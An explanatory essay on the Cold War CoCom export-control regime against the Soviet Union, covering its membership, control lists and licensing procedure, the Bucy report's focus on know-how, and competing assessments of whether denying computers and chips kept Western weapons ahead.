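# Cold War technology controls on the Soviet Union and their effect on the US–Soviet military competition

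## What CoCom was and how it controlled technology

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body through which the United States and its allies agreed on which goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states. They founded it in November 1949, ran it from Paris and disbanded it in 1994. At first they withheld a wide range of industrial goods. Later they argued mostly about advanced technology, especially computers.

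Researchers still disagree about what effect the embargo had. Some credit it with keeping Western weapons ahead of Soviet ones. Others think the Soviet economy would have fallen behind anyway, or that the embargo pushed Moscow into theft, copying and a more intense arms race. The question became a political issue again in October 2022, when the US government banned certain exports of chips and chipmaking machinery to China. *The Return of Export Controls*, by the economist Bown (2023), compares that ban with CoCom's record.

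### Members and the gentlemen's agreement

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain followed in 1985 and Australia in 1989. The seventeen members were then Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality. Swedish and Swiss firms could supply some of the goods on CoCom's lists, and their governments cooperated quietly with CoCom, though not always predictably.

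CoCom had no founding treaty. In *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, doubted that the founders had put anything in writing. Most likely they made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever rules they adopted unanimously. Members had no legal duty to take part or to obey the rules, and the committee could not punish a member that broke them.

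CoCom's informality suited the Europeans. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that several governments doubted the embargo was legal, and some wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Ratifying a treaty would have required them to defend the policy in parliament. West German officials told OTA in the late 1970s that a formal CoCom would probably collapse because other members, especially the French, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

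American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act, which empowered the president to cut off aid to any country that knowingly let embargoed goods through. No president ever did so. By 1955 the trade was worth about $2.5 billion and the aid $2.0 billion, so threatening to cut off aid had lost much of its force, but the allies stayed in CoCom. Officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo complained to OTA about American behaviour, but none of them wanted to sell arms to the Soviet Union.

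### Lists, votes and exceptions

CoCom kept separate lists for arms, for atomic energy and for industrial goods. The first two caused little argument. The industrial list covered dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. It had three grades:

- List I: goods that members agreed not to sell unless CoCom granted an exception.
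- List II: goods that members could sell up to a fixed quantity.
- List III: goods that members could sell, provided they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

Most of the disputes concerned List I, which had ten groups ranging from metalworking machinery to rubber products, including electronics and precision instruments. Many entries set a technical threshold. The American version, for instance, covered vertical hydraulic presses only above 10,000 tons of force. Manufacturers could often sell less capable models freely, and much of the work in Paris consisted of deciding where to set the thresholds. The members never published the list, but some published national lists that were almost identical. The US list also marked the items that the United States had added on its own, so anyone could work out which items were on the CoCom list.

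Every change to the lists and every exception needed a unanimous vote. Bown notes that this was no problem at first, when the allies depended on American aid and the lists mostly followed American interests. The rule became a problem as European and Japanese industry recovered. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, thought unanimity was essential for adding an item, since all members had to be convinced of the need for a new control. But the panel thought it was harmful for removing one, because a single objector could keep a product on the list after everyone else had stopped believing in the ban. The others would then enforce it half-heartedly.

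Members reviewed the whole list in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971, 1974–75 and again from 1979. Under the 1979 procedure, each government sent in its proposed additions and deletions at least four months ahead, others replied with counterproposals, and the delegates settled the text in two rounds. By then, delegates mostly added or dropped a few items and rewrote technical descriptions to keep up with new products.

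Between reviews, member governments could request exceptions for particular sales of listed items, which delegates considered at weekly meetings in Paris. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The committee refused only 12 of 1,380 cases in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, with the United States objecting in 30 of those 31. This low refusal rate is weak evidence of leniency, because governments had little reason to submit requests they expected to fail. A government whose request was refused could still go ahead with the sale by citing its national interest. A State Department official told OTA that this had happened about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, governments did not submit awkward cases at all, because they saw no need to or preferred to settle them privately with their allies.

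### Why computers and chips mattered

The members' interest in electronics followed from a military decision. The Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and conventional weapons than NATO, and Western governments decided that matching them would cost too much. In December 1952 NATO's council put the quality of its forces ahead of their quantity. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder 1991) argues that this also committed the alliance to keeping technology from the other side, since better weapons offset larger numbers only while the other side lacks them.

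Engineers used large computers to design weapons, because the calculations behind a warhead or an aircraft wing are too long to do by hand. Armed forces also used computers in the field to guide missiles, pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea, and pass orders and radar data between units. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, said that export-controlled computers, machine tools and electronics could help produce self-guided rockets, command systems and harder-to-track submarines, among other things. Mainframes, the room-sized computers of the period, were difficult to control because they could handle a factory's payroll and a missile's trajectory equally well.

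Computers are built from transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Workers wired together separate transistors to make early transistor computers. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon with many transistors and the wiring between them formed on it. Chips are very useful in missiles because they take less space and power than separate parts and fail less often, since they have fewer joints to break.

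Designing a chip means working out how its transistors connect and drawing the pattern. This takes skill, but a rival can get much of the design by opening a finished chip and photographing it under a microscope. Making the chip is harder. The manufacturer coats a disc of very pure silicon with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a stencil of the pattern, etches the pattern into the surface, and adds traces of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. The manufacturer then repeats these steps for each further layer, which has to line up almost perfectly with the one below. By the late 1970s the finest lines were a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. A speck of dust, an impure gas or an oven at slightly the wrong temperature ruins the chip. One factory can produce mostly good chips while another using the same design produces mostly scrap, and the second factory's engineers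 can't find out what they are doing wrong by photographing a finished chip. The machinery and working knowledge of a chip plant could therefore be a more valuable export than the chips.

### One computer sale, step by step

In 1978, an American company that wanted to sell a mainframe to a Soviet customer, ostensibly for civilian accounting, would first look it up in the Commodity Control List, the US Commerce Department's catalogue of restricted goods. Some 90 to 95 percent of American exports needed no licence application, but a powerful computer bound for the Soviet Union needed a validated licence.

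The company's application described the machine, the price, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. Commerce officials checked the names against an index of known and suspected violators. A specialist computer division then considered whether the machine was too powerful for the stated job, whether the Soviets could buy something comparable elsewhere, and how likely the buyer was to use it for military work.

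The Commerce Department settled most licence applications alone, but it usually consulted other departments about exports to communist countries. The Defense Department had its own reviewers, and in 1975 it referred nearly all computer cases to an outside research institute. If the departments disagreed, an Operating Committee of senior staff took up the case at its weekly meeting. Its decisions also had to be unanimous. Disputes it could not settle went to progressively more senior officials, and a handful reached the president.

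If the computer was on List I, the sale needed CoCom's approval as well as Washington's. The State Department, which ran a parallel set of committees for CoCom business, had to submit the sale to CoCom in Paris as an exception request. The other member governments then studied the request at home. Some of the smaller ones lacked their own experts and asked industry advisers, which led exporters to suspect that rivals were reading their sales plans. CoCom's rules allowed 18 days for an answer, followed by an automatic two-week extension and further weekly ones if the requesting government agreed. Any member could block the sale or attach conditions, such as limits on use or the substitution of a less capable machine.

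The United States was generally the slowest member to respond to exception requests. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States withheld its opinion more often and for longer than any other member. Some American officials involved did not know there was a deadline. CoCom's review in Paris added an average of about 40 days to the wait for American exporters. In 1978 nearly 2,000 US licence applications overran the legal limit of 90 days. These were only about 3 percent of the total, but they tended to be large orders for advanced equipment.

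If everyone agreed, the company shipped the computer under safeguards. From 1976 CoCom could require the buyer to admit the supplier's Western representatives to the computer room during working hours, or whenever the machine was running, to check what it was doing. Buyers also signed letters stating how the computer would be used. One American official conceded to OTA that these letters might do little, but said "it makes us feel good". Some European businessmen doubted the value of the safeguards, since a breach was hard to detect and harder to punish.

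Computers went through this procedure more than any other product. They made up between half and two-thirds of the value of approved exceptions each year from 1973 to 1977, excluding a few very large proposed sales that fell through.

### Where American rules went further

A French company with the same customer would have applied to the French government, which would have taken the request to CoCom in Paris. If the company was reselling an American computer, it also had to apply to the Commerce Department in Washington, just as an American firm would. The US government claimed authority over American goods and technical data wherever they went, and over American parts inside foreign products. It also claimed authority over foreign companies under American ownership or control, according to the National Academies panel's *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*.

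No other member of CoCom controlled re-exports in this way. In the 1950s the allies accepted this because the United States was the only source of many advanced products and they relied on it for their defence. By the late 1970s it was a standing grievance. French officials complained to OTA that Washington could delay a French sale while American firms supplied the same customer through their European subsidiaries. The National Academies panel concluded that the policy came from distrust of the allies' controls and did not work. If a local government failed to stop a suspicious sale, officials in Washington were unlikely to do better, and by the 1980s European and Japanese firms sold equally advanced products.

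The United States also restricted goods that its allies did not. In 1972 a Senate committee counted 495 classes of goods and technology under joint CoCom control and another 461 that only the United States controlled. By 1979 the number that only the United States controlled had fallen to 38, on a list of about 200 entries.

### From broad embargo to Wassenaar

In the United States, the Export Control Act of 1949 gave the president power to stop the export of any article or technical data that might add to the military potential of a threatening country. It also largely exempted decisions about what to put on the control list from public comment and court review. Exporting became a privilege the government could withhold. The early embargo was broad. CoCom's list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, and according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export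 Controls*, it even included typewriters.

During the Korean War the allies added a China Committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea. Galeev and Sastry describe it as a punishment for China's part in the war, whereas CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower. In 1957 the members began applying the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union.

The list shrank after the fighting in Korea stopped, to 170 items in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. For most of the 1960s it had around 150 or 160. Outsiders estimated these figures from published national lists and private interviews, and a single item could cover one machine or a whole class of machines. The United States took a harder line, and in 1962 Congress amended the 1949 act to cover goods that would strengthen an adversary's economy as well as its armed forces.

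In 1969, at the start of détente (the easing of tension between the superpowers), Congress passed the Export Administration Act, which dropped the language of economic warfare and made encouraging trade national policy. The act still restricted goods that would contribute significantly to an adversary's military potential. Western firms later sold the Soviet Union computers, machine tools and whole factories.

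The Export Administration Act of 1979 also loosened trade controls. Exporters no longer needed a validated licence for a product if foreign suppliers already offered an equivalent, unless the president insisted. But Congress followed the advice of a 1976 Defense Department task force to worry less about finished products and more about know-how, complete factories and keystone equipment, meaning production machinery that can make large quantities of other goods even if the buyer has only a few units. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the allies stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union and spent much of the 1980s tightening the system.

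The members closed CoCom in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was established in 1996. It has 42 participating states, including Russia, and is not directed at any named country. It covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, but its members are not obliged to restrict the goods on its lists. Decisions still require unanimity, so Russia can block changes to the lists.

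## The case that denial kept the West ahead

Supporters of the controls mostly argued that CoCom delayed Soviet access to technology, and few thought it could prevent access for good. In 1979, OTA described a common view that a communist government could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, by finding another supplier or developing the item itself. On this view, the controls worked as long as they made it wait or pay more. Supporters then had to show which goods were worth delaying, and that a few years' delay made a military difference.

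### The Bucy report

According to *National Security and Export Controls*, a RAND study (Klitgaard 1974), American officials in the early 1970s could restrict a product's export if it had military uses and communist countries could not make or obtain it.

The Defense Department task force whose advice Congress followed in 1979 thought this approach protected the wrong things. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired it, and its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the chip subcommittee. Their findings appeared in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report. All four subcommittees thought controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered most.

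They reasoned that a country that learns how to make a product, rather than just buying and using it, can go on to improve it, and the seller can't take the knowledge back. The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology by how much they taught the buyer. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came at the top, along with joint ventures and licences that included extensive teaching. Trade exhibits, sales literature and plain product sales came at the bottom, yet licensing officials were spending most of their time on product sales.

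The task force also wanted tight control of keystone equipment. A machine mattered most if it was the only unusual item in a production line and the buyer could get the rest on the open market. Computer-controlled production and test equipment often met this test.

Bucy's group therefore wanted to loosen some controls and tighten others. It recommended approving most product sales quickly and shortening the CoCom list drastically. But it wanted the United States to stop relying on buyers' promises about how they would use know-how or manufacturing equipment, and to cut off know-how to any CoCom member that let crucial technology reach communist countries. Neutral countries would get only what the United States was willing to sell directly to communist countries.

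The members did not expect any lead to last, because a country that is behind catches up through its own work and the general spread of ideas, while the leader has nobody to learn from. They accepted sales of small, routine improvements once the gap had narrowed, but wanted to refuse anything that would move the buyer up a level in one jump. They thought controls worked best in fast-changing technologies.

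The task force argued that even civilian computers improved the Soviets' "cultural" preparedness to use advanced technology. A ministry that ran a large computer for its accounts would train programmers and technicians and learn to manage complex systems, and the state could later move those people to military work. Inspections could not prevent this. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with a short list, because it counts against almost any sale of a large computer, even to an honest buyer.

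The subcommittees reached similar conclusions separately, which gives their advice some weight. But they relied on their members' experience and did not measure how much time the controls had gained. Many members also worked for firms that stood to benefit from freer product sales.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Defense Department to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List, emphasizing the Bucy report's three categories: know-how, keystone equipment and products sold with advanced operating or maintenance instructions. Bucy had wanted a shorter control list, but none followed. At hearings of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, published as *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), Senator Sam Nunn complained that the government controlled so many items that it lost track of the ones the Soviets wanted most. Five years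 later a National Academies panel was still asking for a simpler and more focused list of critical technologies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

### How a late chip makes a late weapon

The argument for delay depends on how long weapons take to build. Engineers choose a missile's electronics years before it enters service, and they need parts that a factory can supply reliably and in quantity. If Soviet factories cannot yet make a suitable chip, the engineers must wait for it or design the missile around a weaker one. If the factory needs Western machinery to make the chip and the West withholds it, both the chip and the missile come late, and by then NATO may have fielded a better weapon.

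According to the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985), the Soviet military needed half as long as the United States to turn a new technology into a fielded weapon. Western companies, meanwhile, often sold new electronics commercially before Western forces had put them into weapons.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States needs ten years to field a weapon built around a new chip and the Soviet Union needs five. If both get the chip in the same year, the Soviet weapon arrives five years earlier. The American weapon arrives first only if the Soviets get the chip more than five years late. The Heritage Foundation concluded that the West needed a long lead and that it also had to control sensitive commercial products. If the claim about Soviet speed was right, though, much of the Western lead in electronics was lost before the technology reached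 the armed forces.

### What a lag of several years amounts to

A lag of a few years matters more in chips than in most products because chips improve so quickly. If chip performance doubles every T years, a country that is L years behind has the chips the leader had L years ago. The leader's performance has since doubled L/T times, so its chips are better by a factor of 2^(L/T).

If the doubling time T is two years, an 11-year lag produces a performance gap of 2^5.5, or about 45-fold, and a five-year lag produces a gap of 2^2.5, or about 6-fold. Every two years of extra delay doubles the gap, which is why supporters of the controls cared about even short delays. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If performance doubles every three years instead, an 11-year lag produces a gap of only about 13-fold.

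Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw export controls under President Reagan, told Congress that the American lead in computers and microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1960s to 3–5 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). By the formula, with a two-year doubling time, the lead fell from 32–64-fold to about 3–6-fold.

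The formula compares each side's best chips, but armies fight with the equipment they already have. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report, notes that Western military hardware often used older technology than the commercial market offered. It also found that Soviet equipment in the field was as modern as Western equipment in many categories, although the West generally led in the most advanced weapons. In the example above, a five-year lag in chips produces no lag in weapons, even though the formula gives a 6-fold gap.

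Many military tasks need a certain amount of computing and gain little from more, so a chip that is six times as fast does not make a missile six times as accurate. Perle himself told Congress that the world's most accurate intercontinental missile warhead was Soviet, and attributed this to American techniques for making the ball bearings in its guidance system. His example supports the concern in the Bucy report about manufacturing methods, but it also shows that a country could be well behind in chips and still be ahead in a weapon.

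The formula also ignores quantity. A Soviet factory might make its first working chip five years after an American factory did, then take several more years to mass-produce it. Most importantly, the formula gives the same result whether CoCom or bad management in Soviet factories caused the lag.

### How much of the lead came from the controls

Maurice Mountain directed the Defense Department's export control work and sat on Bucy's task force. Lind and Mastanduno report that he estimated in *Foreign Policy* in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. With a two-year doubling time, that lead amounts to a 2- to 6-fold advantage. But "contributed to" doesn't specify how much of the lead came from the controls, and Mountain was judging a policy he helped run.

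Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, had no such stake. In *Trade and Technology in Soviet-Western Relations* (1981), he concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Lind and Mastanduno call his study authoritative and agree that the controls plausibly helped. But they find it hard to separate the effect of the controls from the effects of faster innovation by Western firms and the Soviet economy's poor use of whatever technology it obtained.

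There is better evidence that the controls were a nuisance to Soviet buyers. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the 1987 report, the panel cited intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they obtained illegally. Soviet documents suggested that they met only about a third of their requirements each year. The panel inferred that the controls made acquiring technology slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it. That would satisfy the modest standard OTA described. But the panel did not know how much these delays had held up Soviet weapons, and the lead-time argument depends on that.

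### The Reagan Pentagon's case

Reagan's officials argued mainly from the controls' failures. A CIA paper that Nunn put into the 1982 hearing record warned that the West's lead in weapons quality was eroding. It attributed the rapid growth of a Soviet military chip industry to large legal and illegal purchases of Western equipment. In September 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office made a similar case to the public in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which blamed Soviet acquisitions for narrowing the Western lead, particularly in microelectronics.

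Perle stressed the cost to American taxpayers. He told Congress that Soviet military use of American technology had forced the United States to develop new ballistic missiles and air defences years earlier than planned. He also said that spending per tank had risen by 400 percent to cope with Soviet advances that drew on Western armour. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, complained that the United States was paying twice, first to develop a technology and then to offset the Soviet use of it. McLaughlin (1990), in *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, went further and wrote that superior military technology had perhaps done more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union.

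If leaks had shrunk the Western lead, stopping them would presumably have preserved more of it. This is a reasonable argument for stricter controls, but weaker evidence that the existing controls had kept the West ahead, because on Perle's figures most of the lead in computers and microelectronics disappeared while CoCom was in operation. The National Academies panel, by contrast, put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that the gap was closing. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, since Perle was talking about computers and microelectronics and the panel about dual-use technology in general.

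### What the Pentagon thought lost technology would cost

In 1985 the Defense Department published the only major attempt up to then to put a price on the benefits of the controls, *Assessing the Effect of Technology Transfer on U.S./Western Security*. The study started from about 2,000 licence applications. A group of military and technical experts picked out 79, most of them applications from 1983 and 1984 to export directly to the Soviet bloc that the government had rejected. The experts judged that these cases involved militarily important, state-of-the-art technology that the Soviets could probably copy. They then estimated what would have happened if Washington had approved the sales and the Soviets had made full use of the technology:

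| | Estimated total over 13 years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet savings | $6.6–13.3 billion | about $0.5–1.0 billion |
| Extra US and allied defence spending | $7.3–14.6 billion | about $0.6–1.1 billion |

Even the highest of these annual figures was less than half a percent of what the United States alone spent on defence in 1985. But the figures covered only 79 applications. The study also gave a much larger estimate of $20–50 billion a year for what the whole Soviet acquisition programme might be costing the West. Supporters of the controls often repeated that estimate, but the National Academies panel found nothing in the study's text to support it.

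The panel found the method unconvincing too. The study's analysts had not checked whether the Soviets already had the technologies, could get them elsewhere, or could have used them in their factories. They treated every refused licence as a successful denial, an assumption that becomes less realistic each year as other suppliers appear and smugglers find ways around the controls. They also explained only some of the criteria behind the experts' dollar estimates. The panel asked the Defense Department for the underlying data and did not receive them.

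Perle denounced the panel's report and suggested that its members cared more about business profits than national security. Several did run high-technology companies, but the chairman, Lew Allen, had led both the Air Force and the National Security Agency, and the members included a former defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and a former deputy director of the CIA, Bobby Inman. The panel's members thought the controls had a compelling justification and had not called for an end to them. They took the 79 cases as a sign that most of the benefit probably came from a fairly narrow range of products, and thought officials were spreading their efforts too widely. An American customs officer based abroad told them that he and his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

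## The cases that denial mattered little or backfired

Some critics of CoCom thought the controls mattered little because Soviet factories could not make good use of Western technology even when they got it. Others thought the controls did harm. They argued that the controls pushed Moscow into copying and theft, set the United States against its allies, cost Western firms business, and deprived the West of the knowledge and leverage that come with trade.

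### Technology the Soviets could not absorb

In 1987, the National Academies panel thought that even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to narrow the West's lead much, as long as the West kept innovating at its usual pace. The panel's members suspected that the Soviet habit of acquiring Western equipment had prolonged the Soviet lag or even widened it, especially in computing, because most of the equipment was already dated.

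A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a Soviet ministry obtains each new Western machine three years after it goes on sale and takes another four years to start producing its own version. Soviet products will then stay seven years behind, however many machines the ministry acquires. If lifting the controls cut the three-year wait to one year, the lag would fall to five years. With chip performance doubling every two years, the Western advantage would shrink from about 11-fold to about 6-fold. In this example, slow production causes four years of the lag and the controls cause only two, but those two years still double the performance gap.

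The panel had some evidence that mass production was the hard part. American firms setting up plants abroad needed great care and considerable time to duplicate their own products in quantity, even with full access to the equipment and process details. A Soviet engineer with a smuggled sample had far less information. The panel concluded that losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily, except for keystone equipment such as the precision ball-bearing grinders that the Soviets had once bought legally.

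A smuggled machine comes without the supplier's help, so the controls may also have made foreign technology harder to absorb. Legal sales are a better test of how well Soviet industry could absorb it. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson's research on the Soviet chemical industry, which bought Western plants openly but continued to depend on foreign suppliers. In one case, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". They also point out that it remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so CoCom failed if its purpose was to prevent that.

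Export controls could do little about spying either. Western intelligence officials told the panel that espionage helped the Soviet military more than diversion or legal purchases did. Soviet agents obtained secrets about technologies such as look-down radar, which lets a fighter detect aircraft flying below it.

The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired in the West were under some form of export control. According to the National Academies panel, this share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when the controls were looser. The unchanged share is only weak evidence that the tightening achieved little, because the total number of items acquired could have fallen, and adding items to the control lists would have raised the share even if Soviet buyers had changed nothing.

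The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* (1987) reported that the controls had not significantly improved American security. The panel's own verdict was milder: its members thought it would be foolhardy to make militarily critical technology easier to get, and *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* quotes a denial that they were recommending a greater flow of technology to the East. They doubted that the Soviets could catch up by importing technology, which is a weaker claim than that the controls had no effect.

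### Copying, theft and dependence

The simplest version of the second argument is that if a country is denied a computer, it will copy or steal one. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, gives a more complicated account, in which the trouble began when the West relaxed its controls.

In 1967, under pressure from its allies, the United States began to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. That December, the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign computer designs and moved resources away from its own. Cappiello argues that CoCom's leniency harmed the communist world, because easier access persuaded Moscow to depend on the West and the remaining controls then limited it to old models.

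She estimates that the capacity of Western machines doubled at least four times between a Soviet institute's first application for a foreign computer and when the machine was working. At her rate of one doubling every 18 months, four doublings take six years and increase capacity 16-fold. But Soviet offices caused much of the delay. They took about 18 months to translate and clear foreign documents, and factories lost another year and a half to two years because they didn't start preparing for production until all the paperwork had arrived. Cappiello adds that CoCom's review could take several years. That is much longer than the late-1970s average of about 40 days, though in the late 1960s some requests waited months just for Washington's reply.

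Cappiello infers the link between the American and Soviet decisions largely from how quickly one followed the other. Her own evidence shows that the Soviets were interested in foreign designs before the American concession. In 1966 Soviet officials were already negotiating with West German and British computer firms, and engineers were trying to build a machine that used IBM's instructions. The concession may have decided a debate that had already begun in Moscow.

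She concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap, and that American officials at times did not realise how well the controls were working. So she agrees with CoCom's supporters that the controls held the Soviets back, although she also describes a Soviet mistake that Western policy encouraged.

The controls can explain only part of the theft. Soviet spies wanted classified weapons technology, which no Western government would have sold under any trade policy. Freer trade would have removed the reason for much of the smuggling of controlled goods, but the panel ranked smuggling as less valuable to the Soviet military than espionage.

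Some Americans thought trade would give the West influence, and advocates hoped it would draw Eastern Europe away from Moscow. A statement in the record of a 1968 congressional hearing called trade one of the few constructive channels to hostile countries and suggested that it might prove one of the most powerful tools of national policy. Sales also brought information. Cappiello points out that the suppliers' staff who checked on computers after a sale could note which spare parts the buyer needed. Western governments learned nothing comparable from a smuggled machine or a Soviet copy.

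The influence a country gains by selling technology has limits. A seller has leverage only if it can stop selling, and that possibility gives the buyer a reason to find another source. In the 1970s, imported technology made up an estimated 10 to 12 percent of Soviet investment, yet this did not deter Moscow from invading Afghanistan.

### Quarrels with allies

The allies' worst quarrel followed the declaration of martial law in Poland in December 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies supplying a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Lind and Mastanduno quote the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher: "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister accused Washington of economic warfare against its allies. European governments told their firms to ignore the American order and fulfil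 their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

The United States, however, imposed the pipeline sanctions alone and outside CoCom, to punish Soviet behaviour. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), the full National Academies report containing the chapters cited earlier, criticises Washington for confusing such punishments with controls on military technology and for not consulting its allies first. The pipeline affair is therefore better evidence against mixing the two policies than against CoCom.

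But CoCom also caused friction among its members. In August 1967 American officials were discussing a French threat to leave. According to Cappiello, the United States in 1968 controlled 1,300 categories of goods that CoCom did not, and Eastern Europe could readily get 1,100 of them from America's allies. In the mid-1980s the United States pressed for stricter treatment of the Soviet Union while sending CoCom a large number of requests to sell advanced technology to China. European and Japanese officials suspected that the United States wanted the Chinese market for itself.

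American re-export rules further annoyed the allies, and many foreign firms seem to have ignored the rules. Independent foreign companies submitted only about 10 percent of applications to re-export American goods, and the rest came from American firms and their affiliates. The National Academies panel called the effect on alliances "increasingly corrosive".

Lax enforcement could do damage too. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, had refused to sell advanced milling machines to the Soviets, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government replied that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom did not work very well. A supporter of the controls could fairly cite this case to argue for stricter enforcement.

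CoCom survived these disputes. The panel found that nobody in the alliance seriously challenged the idea that Soviet acquisition of leading Western technology was a military threat, and it credited American pressure with making CoCom more effective during the 1980s.

### Sales lost to other suppliers

By the mid-1980s, American licensing officials were mostly supervising trade between friendly countries. About 90 percent of individual licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries, and a third of these were for goods that firms could have shipped even to the Soviet bloc without CoCom's prior approval.

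The Export Administration Act of 1979 exempted goods if an equivalent was on sale outside the controls, but the panel found that the process for exempting them had virtually broken down. The law set no deadline for investigating whether a product was available abroad, and the Defense Department could in practice veto the finding. The panel also thought it impractical to control "technological commodities", such as some personal computers and memory chips, which manufacturers produced in huge numbers and sold worldwide.

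The Pentagon and the CIA once tried to build a database of every technology the Soviets had or wanted, so that a licensing officer could enter a product's specifications and get a decision. According to Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique written as the Cold War ended, the project collapsed because technology changed too fast and the intelligence was too patchy. Kuttner argued that refusing a licence no longer kept a product off the market and only gave the sale to a foreign competitor. In 1989 the German company Siemens agreed to sell the Soviet Union a billion dollars' worth of personal computers, after the Commerce Department had discouraged the American firm Atari from applying for licences for a similar deal.

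Restrictions could also help create new suppliers. In the 1960s Washington refused to let France use American computers for its nuclear force, and Kuttner says this prompted the French government to build up a national computer industry. The French firm Bull then sold machines to the Soviet Union. One from 1967 was still running at the Moscow office of the Soviet news agency Tass more than twenty years later, because the US government would not let IBM sell Tass a modern one. The sale supports Kuttner's point about rival suppliers, but the controls also kept a Soviet customer on an old computer.

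Kuttner had help from American trade associations, which wanted looser rules, so his examples may not be typical. The National Academies panel tried to measure the losses. Its consultants estimated that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985:

| Source of loss | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales to other Western countries | 5.9 |
| Sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Firms' administrative costs | 0.5 |
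| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Refused licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on foreign affiliates' sales | 0.5 |

The consultants estimated what the United States lost by being stricter than its allies, comparing the American rules with a situation in which every CoCom member ran the same controls. They did not estimate the cost of the embargo itself, but Kuttner treated their figure as the cost of the control system, and the Christian Science Monitor reported the whole sum as lost sales. The panel published the estimate to give a sense of scale and did not base its findings on it.

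In a survey of 170 American companies, 52 percent reported losing sales in the previous year mainly because of the controls. These companies had an interest in saying so. A change in the rules for analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify and measure substances, gives firmer evidence. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the categories of these instruments from licensing, and consultants estimated that by the third quarter exports were about 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Late that year the department reimposed many of the controls, and by the third quarter of 1985 the consultants put exports 12 percent lower than they would have been without the reversal. The estimates took account of exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, so the controls probably caused these changes in exports.

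The panel worried about security as well as profits. Firms that lose sales have less to spend on research, and each customer that switches to a foreign supplier helps build up another possible source of technology for Moscow.

### Where the criticisms conflict

The claim that the controls did nothing to the Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with the claim that they provoked a large Soviet response. If Soviet industry could absorb little Western technology, withholding it changed little and gave Moscow little to react to. Blaming CoCom for Soviet copying and smuggling means accepting that it denied the Soviets things they badly wanted.

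The conflict between these two arguments does not affect every complaint about the controls. A critic can consistently call them useless against Moscow and expensive for the West. An American instrument maker lost orders whether or not the lack of its instruments hurt the Soviets, and European governments resented American rules regardless of their effect on Soviet factories.

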